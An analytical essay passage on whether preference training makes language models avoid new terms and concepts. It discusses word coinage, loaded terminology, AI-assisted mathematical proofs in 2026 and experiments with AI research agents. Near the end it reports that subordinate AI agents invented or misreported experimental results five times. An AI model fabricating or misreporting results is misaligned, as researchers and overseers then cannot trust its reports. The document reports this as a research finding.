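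These results show that counting new words could miss many new concepts, and that the number missed could differ between languages. The English data contain 518 reused words and 2,828 compounds. A search for unfamiliar spellings would miss all 518 reused words, as well as compounds written with a space, such as "urban renewal". In the French data, reused words outnumber compounds by 529 to 409. These figures depend on which concepts the dictionaries list, so they are not estimates of how languages in general name things.

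Counting new word forms would also exaggerate how inventive language models are compared with people, since the models in Wu and Sun's slang study reused old words much less than people do. It could make preference training look more harmful than it is, if a trained model expressed the same distinctions by giving plain words explicit definitions. It would be better to search for definitions, whether the word is new or old, and then check whether the model keeps to them.

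### The case for coining freely

In *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2023) argues that people should make many more words and get better at making them. He proposes that people who work on hard new problems develop methods for naming things together, because difficult new thoughts need new language. A word makes it easier to return to an idea later and build on it.

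Benson-Tilsen argues that people remember the ideas they have words for and lose the others, so it always seems as if every useful idea already has a name. If he is right, the apparent lack of a need for new terms is weak evidence that we don't need them. But nobody can count the lost ideas, so the argument can't show that there are many. He describes the essay as speculative.

His tests for whether to coin a word include whether one already exists and whether a short phrase would do. Claude's long metaphor for "fail fast" would not have passed these tests.

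*Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* argues that readers learn a new term with almost no effort, and remember it at once, when it names a distinction they have already half noticed. This is its answer to the objection that new terms take effort to learn and are mostly useless. It concedes that lists of invented words for emotions, with entries such as "sonder", tend to be annoying and easy to forget, but it attributes the effort to being made to learn distinctions one doesn't care about. It adds that people forget useless terms anyway.

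This reply works well for people who can ignore terms they don't need, but less well for those who have to understand a report that depends on the unfamiliar terms, as users of coding agents do. It also covers only terms for distinctions that the reader is already close to making, which excludes the essay's main example. The essay's author learned Nonviolent Communication, a set of rules that replaces accusations such as "you betrayed me" with descriptions of what happened and how the speaker felt. The rules seem like a pointless exercise in translation at first, but after four or five hours of practice over a couple of weeks, he began to notice something false in the sentences they forbid.

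A rater who met those rules in a single answer would probably have marked the answer down, and the author's account suggests that his first reaction would have been a poor guide to the rules' value. His later approval isn't decisive either, because someone who has spent hours practising a vocabulary has a reason to think it worthwhile.

### The danger of suggestive names

The opposite worry is that a name can persuade people of something nobody has shown. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Alex Turner applies this to AI research. He quotes an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understood anything.

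Turner thinks that the terms "reward", "agent" and "optimal" mislead researchers in a similar way. A reward in training is only a score, but the everyday word suggests something the model wants, and Turner believes that researchers have confused the two meanings when predicting what advanced systems will do. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of work to such confusion.

One reader replied that people should criticise bad arguments, not the words used in them. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, and he doesn't want to prove each time that he isn't talking about a conscious feeling. If a loaded word leads someone to a bad inference, he said, a critic can replace the word with its definition and show where the argument fails. Turner answered that he mostly criticises terms only when he also sees a mistake in reasoning, but that he sees such mistakes often and that new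 researchers are especially likely to be misled.

Another commenter said he follows the reader's policy by keeping two interpretations of a loaded word in mind until one of them causes a problem, which he can't do when he is tired. Asking for a concrete example is easier, but it doesn't help with a written text whose author isn't there to answer. This seems to me the weak point of leaving language alone, because most people read most arguments without making that effort.

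Turner's argument is mainly about using old words in new senses, so it is compatible with coining new words freely. Faraday had made much the same complaint about "electro-positive" and "electro-negative", which he called "much too significant". He wrote that the theory behind them might be wrong, and that the words would do "great injury to science" by constantly suggesting it. He therefore coined words that suggested less.

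A suggestive name is easy to understand at once but may bring in assumptions that nobody notices. Neutral names such as "anode" remain usable when the theory changes, though they confuse people at first. Judges who compare single answers experience the confusion but have little chance to see the assumptions, so their votes should favour suggestive names. Nobody has tested for this possible harm from preference training, which a count of new terms could not detect because the number might stay the same.

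### Approval as a filter

These histories show that immediate disapproval of a new term can be mistaken, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is. We know about the resistance to "scientist" because the word won acceptance and historians became curious about it. Many other terms met the same resistance and deserved it, and no one wrote their histories. Some good terms must also have disappeared early, and they are missing from the record too.

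The acronyms are a better guide to the proportions, so suppose that 2 in every 1,000 new labels are worth keeping, and that first readers judge 90% of good and bad labels alike correctly. They will approve 1.8 of the good ones and about 100 of the others, so 98% of what they approve will be useless. Readers who rejected everything would make only two mistakes in 1,000, but those two might be "ion" and "gene". Counting mistakes ignores how valuable such words are, however rare, so by that standard a model that never coined a term would look almost perfect, and paid raters who lean towards familiar wording would look sensible.

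The first readers of a new scientific term are unreliable judges of it, but terms have had more than one chance to win acceptance. Faraday could answer an objection, add a footnote or appeal to Whewell. "Scientist" stayed in use in America while British editors kept it out of their journals, and philosophers kept using "consilience" until Wilson took it up. When preference training compares two answers, nobody can explain the losing term afterward, and the resulting model gives the same default to everyone who uses it. Comparisons taken from longer conversations would come closer to giving a new term a second chance.

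## Research with AI on unfamiliar problems

Suppose a hospital researcher is studying nurses who sleep well and like their jobs but make more mistakes in the third week of a new rota. She asks a model what is wrong, and it returns the nearest familiar term, "burnout", along with a standard questionnaire. The questionnaire covers exhaustion and disillusionment, which these nurses don't have, so they score normally and the researcher concludes there is nothing to study.

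In ordinary writing, a writer who lacks a word has to use a longer phrase. In research on an unfamiliar problem, a missing word can also change what people measure and which explanations they consider, which is why Faraday stopped writing "poles". If preference training makes familiar wording more likely, it should do the most harm where that wording fits worst.

### Whether existing words are enough

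Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words can't be enough for understanding AI systems, because people and machines have different concepts. They see interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as partly a communication problem. They propose new words that would let people refer to and control the machine's concepts, and teach the machine human ones. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they gave a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

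English already has words for length and variety, so the demonstration shows that a new word can be a convenient control but doesn't show that existing vocabulary is inadequate. Later work on neologism learning better supports that premise, because it found that "lack" had a meaning for two models that no English speaker would have guessed.

Another objection is that an unfamiliar concept may not need a new word, because someone can usually define it with existing words. Avoiding repeated definitions is a good reason to coin a word for something people mention constantly, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that we can't understand AI without new vocabulary.

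Researchers can also coin a word too early. If they name a pattern in a model's activity before they know whether it is one thing or several, the name will suggest that it is one thing. An invented name avoids the misleading associations of a borrowed one, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the pattern.

If preference training suppresses new concepts and vocabulary, it could also make that suppression harder to notice. A model asked to explain its own workings would give the closest phrase that readers accept, and readers would have no way to tell how well the phrase matched those workings. Nobody seems to have tested this.

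### The doubts of 2025

In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that language models could produce any new concepts. Cole Wyeth wrote on an online forum that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science and had proved no theorem that anyone cared about. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski quoted this, asked for counterexamples and offered a second-hand story about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist assumed the idea was already on the internet, but searched for it and found nothing.

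The other examples people offered had weaknesses. One AI system proposed a hypothesis that matched a research team's unpublished finding, but a commenter reported that the team had given the system one of its related papers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a record-sized solution to a problem in combinatorics, but only after its language model wrote millions of programs for an automatic search to test.

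According to a reply that appears to be Wyeth's, proving any open conjecture would change his mind, unless someone had made up the conjecture for the purpose. His general standard was "conceptual knowledge production". At the time, the two requirements seemed much the same.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argues for coining words more freely, expected models to make gains on problems that could be solved with enough algebra, but he didn't think such gains indicated much. He would be more impressed if models originated mathematical concepts. He said he would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning, found them interesting and used them in further theory. He allowed that even then, some new concepts might be easy to find.

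Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* tried to explain why language models had not made a breakthrough. One possible reason was that models are frozen after training, so they can't learn from what they have just worked out. Another was that they think only when given a task, whereas people also have ideas about things they aren't working on. Gwern proposed a background process to imitate this. It would pick two stored concepts at random, have one model look for a connection and another judge the result, and save anything good for later combinations. Nearly all the pairs would be useless, so he guessed that the process might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

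Neither of Gwern's explanations involves preference training. If he is right, a base model would have had the same poor record, so the lack of breakthroughs in 2025 is not good evidence for the suppression view.

### New mathematics in 2026

Models met the requirement about open conjectures in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only barely faster than n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model used results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10^−38. Even this small excess is enough to refute the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction to about n^1.014.

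The next major result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. A condition on the map's derivatives guarantees that near any point, different inputs give different outputs. According to the conjecture, any map that meets this condition gives different outputs for different inputs everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that meets the condition but gives the same output for some different inputs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that his announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

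Checking the map takes a short calculation, because it sends three different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why finding it was much harder. The derivative condition requires 1,329 coefficients to vanish, but a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

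Mathematicians then worked out why the map exists. In Tao's version, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic, and the map can't be undone overall. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to the pair leaves it clear which factor was which, so the map can be undone locally. The last step restricts the construction to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that one type of slice works, but says he has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

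This explanation uses only concepts that mathematicians already had. People understood most of the new object the model found without needing new vocabulary, which is some evidence against the idea that whatever machines find will be beyond our existing words. But Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong report in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the model gave no explanation of the map. They can explain which terms appear in the formula, but still can't explain their coefficients.

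The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for a new concept. OpenAI published it on 6 October 2026 as one of 372 results. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for doing so is unlikely to exist. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first reaction, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a test detect errors by reading only a small part of it. Moshkovitz said that this code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that researchers already had for such proofs.

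If Moshkovitz's reading is right, a model invented a mathematical object that experts in the area didn't have. But she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and said that many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the part of the proof built around the noise test guarantees, it combined claims from all over the paper into a usable statement. This is one anecdote, but it fits the view that a model's default way of writing can obscure ideas that it can explain when asked.

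Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with a formal proof of 17.4 million lines. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Every term in a Lean proof must be defined, and its meaning can't drift. But Lean doesn't check whether a definition is an interesting idea, and the proof is too long for anyone to find the interesting ones by reading it.

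These results also bear on Gwern's explanation. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the October results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Solving famous problems evidently doesn't require a huge background search. But Gwern proposed such a search for finding connections that nobody would think to ask about, and people had already asked all of these questions.

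*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, mentions another possible reason for the change since 2025. Developers had moved from training models on human text to training them directly against results that a program can check. If that is the reason, the discoveries may have come from the stage of training that doesn't depend on human preferences. But the note reports no clear acceleration in seven records of progress in optimisation, such as the speed of training a small language model. Most of those are also easy to check, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation.

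### Whether others reuse the ideas

Benson-Tilsen's test depends on what mathematicians do next. The best evidence of reuse comes from the unit distance result. Quanta Magazine reports that the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that within days people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the result has inspired further developments. But people reused a way of connecting two existing subjects, not a newly defined concept.

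Some of the October proofs also reuse human ideas in surprising places. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field. He and others had used it in two papers, and he then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", and they may well be, but their central concept was his.

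New objects may remain in use for longer as mathematicians generalise them. Quanta Magazine describes another object that Alpöge constructed with AI assistance, one that an influential 1996 paper had asserted couldn't exist. One mathematician expects a "little bit of a zoo" of related objects to follow. Another cautioned that mathematicians had only just begun to digest the proof.

None of these mathematicians names a definition that a model introduced and others have since adopted, but it is too early to conclude much from this. Henry Wilton, in the same collection as Sauer, expects that checking and digesting the October proofs in his field will take months, and terms such as "ion" took decades to be accepted. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could find many uses for the new ideas once they understand them. Moshkovitz's strange code would be worth tracking. If complexity theorists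 name it and use it in other proofs, a model will have met Benson-Tilsen's test at least once, although he asked for many such concepts.

The successes rule out the strongest version of the suppression view only if the models had gone through preference training. Even then, they don't show how much that training reduced the models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems, if at all. Measuring that would require giving the same problems to otherwise identical models that had no preference training.

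### Solving a problem and framing one

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems that people had already stated, and published results on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of these and settled special cases of another 27%. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians who responded to the October results, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Much of the conceptual work behind a decades-old conjecture is already done, because somebody chose the definitions and noticed that the question mattered.

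There is less evidence about whether models can do that part. In Demski's discussion, one commenter mentioned a mathematics paper whose human co-authors credited language models with suggesting an interesting conjecture, although another commenter doubted that the results were new. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt, in which a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low in novelty and generality. Giving the agent one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research it did.

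AI reviewers are poor judges of novelty, so those ratings are weak evidence. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, then had better judges, researchers who had written those papers, review the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing for experiments.

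The agents did all the engineering themselves, from debugging rented machines to running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not their worst problem. Both reviewers said the agents' initial hypotheses were similar to their own early approaches.

When those hypotheses failed in tests on small or artificial datasets, the agents quickly gave them up and moved to less ambitious ones. A reviewer of the personas paper saw the ideas grow "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for good reasons, and the agents responded mainly by adding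 caveats. Neither agent tried a fundamentally different way of looking at the question, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

This failure to reframe a problem is close to what a shortage of new concepts would look like in practice. But we can't determine the cause from the experiment, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions. The agents also had to produce a paper and had no way to report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. The experiment covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, had many of the same problems.

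Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which had frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play a complex board game. The models could write notes on what they had learned, but their play had not improved after 30 attempts.

The rejected papers were about machine learning, where an idea usually has to be tested with an experiment, whereas a mathematician or a model can discard a bad approach to a proof after some thought. The mathematical successes were also selected from many attempts, with 372 results published out of about 4,000. A model that succeeded on a tenth of open-ended research questions would probably have failed on both of the questions in the rejected papers too.

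### Do published ideas contract?

If researchers rely on similar models, their ideas might become more alike. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in all 38.9 million papers from 2010 to 2025 listed in a large public index for medicine and social science. The paper also includes the survey in which scientists favoured AI-generated hypotheses that resembled their own.

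They used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. A field's centre is the average of its points, and its radius is their average distance from that centre. They tracked how far each year's centre was from the 2010 centre and whether the radius grew or shrank.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the centres of both fields moved away from their old positions faster than before, especially in medicine. The radius grew at first and then contracted in medicine. A field's centre can move without the field narrowing, so the evidence for contraction comes only from medicine.

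This compares periods, not papers written with and without AI, so it can't show what preference training did, or even that AI was responsible. Other things changed at about the same time. Research on the pandemic, for example, grew quickly and then declined, which could affect both the centre and the radius of medicine. Even if ChatGPT was responsible, it combined a base model, SFT and preference training, and any of these could have contributed. In the survey, all 26 models that proposed hypotheses were trained to follow instructions, so there was no base model to compare them with. One gap Bao and colleagues found is that the models seldom proposed that two things are unrelated. They attribute this to the published literature, because scientists seldom publish such findings.

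The radius measures subject matter, so a paper that introduces a new concept while studying a familiar disease would sit close to other papers about that disease. A field could therefore contract by this measure even as its number of concepts grew.

The study's test of reward models is more relevant to preference training. Bao and colleagues gave three leading reward models pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, and checked whether the models gave a higher score to the one the scientist considered more novel. They did so 47% to 51% of the time, which is close to chance. In this test, the reward models neither favoured novel hypotheses nor penalised them, whereas the suppression view would predict a penalty. However, all of the hypotheses came from language models, so few of them may have been unusual enough to trigger one.

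Training can improve this. Bao and colleagues trained reward models on the scientists' ratings, and the biology model agreed with scientists about novelty 69% of the time. For comparison, two human peer reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. Developers could use such a model to reward novelty directly, but it would also learn the scientists' tastes. When deciding whether to pursue an idea, the scientists cared more about how likely it was to be true than how novel it was.

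### Working with unsettled terms

Researchers can change how they use a model, even though they can't change how a company trained it. Three problems are especially likely when a subject has no settled vocabulary, and each has a remedy that takes fairly little effort. Nobody has tested whether these remedies improve research, so the evidence for them is indirect.

A model may describe a new phenomenon with an existing term that doesn't fit it. When the hospital researcher asked about the third-week mistakes, the model answered "burnout", and she built her study on that one framing. She could instead have asked for five descriptions of the mistakes, at least two of which use no existing diagnosis, and for an observation that would distinguish each from the rest. One description might be that nurses stop double-checking once the rota feels familiar. If so, the mistakes should occur mostly in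 routine tasks, whereas exhaustion should cause more of them late in a shift.

Asking for several answers at once recovered much of the variety that training had removed from poems and jokes, so there is reason to expect it to help here. But Kirgis and colleagues' experience suggests that a list of framings isn't enough. Their personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It tried one, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. The instructions had called for 48 hours but allowed another copy of the model to approve an earlier finish. The researcher should therefore decide for herself when to drop a framing, and check that the test that ruled it out was fair.

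A researcher can mistake an empty label for a finding. Suppose the model now describes the nurses as having "rota lag". This sounds like a discovery, and Bao and colleagues warn that unfamiliar phrasing alone can make an idea sound original. The researcher should ask for a definition, one case that fits it and one that looks similar but doesn't. The model might define rota lag as a rise in mistakes between the first and third weeks of a new rota, in nurses whose sleep and workload haven't changed. A nurse whose mistakes rose after her ward lost staff would not count. The definition makes the term usable, and also makes it easier to see that the term only describes the pattern and doesn't explain it.

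There is some evidence that testing a definition catches problems that reading it would miss. In the work on neologism learning, most of the model's own definitions worked well when researchers tested them, but one produced only 32% of the intended effect. It is best to choose the test cases before looking at the results, because a model can easily adjust a definition to fit data it has already seen.

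Asking the question helps only if someone acts on the answer. The personas agent measured traits such as verbosity with a fixed list of words. Its own AI reviewer asked how such a list could measure verbosity rather than topic, and the human reviewer later called the measure "weak and potentially circular". The agent had the AI reviewer's objection before it submitted the paper, but gave it no more weight than the many others.

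The meaning of a term can shift during a project. Two months in, the model might be counting any rise in mistakes after a change of rota as rota lag. The totals would go up, and the researcher might conclude that the problem was spreading. A glossary would help her notice the shift. It can be a short file that the model reads at the start of every session, listing each term with its definition, its test cases and the date of any change.

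Long projects need something like this. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied acknowledged rules about exploration early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded their page limit. Kirgis and colleagues think that instructions got lost when the software condensed the agents' earlier work to save space. A definition could get lost the same way. But rereading may not be enough. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model read a file containing nearly all the instructions at every turn, and many of the same failures still occurred. However, this was a single run, and it didn't test whether terms kept their meaning.

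Checking a model's work seems to be more effective than giving it reminders. During the experiments, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had explicit instructions to check their work, and it caught all five. A researcher could similarly have a fresh copy of the model compare every use of "rota lag" in a draft with the glossary definition and list the uses that don't match.

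The researcher should be able to change a definition in the glossary if the data give her a good reason. If she finds, for example, that only medication errors rise in the third week, she should narrow the term, record the date of the change, and recount the nurses she classified under the old definition.
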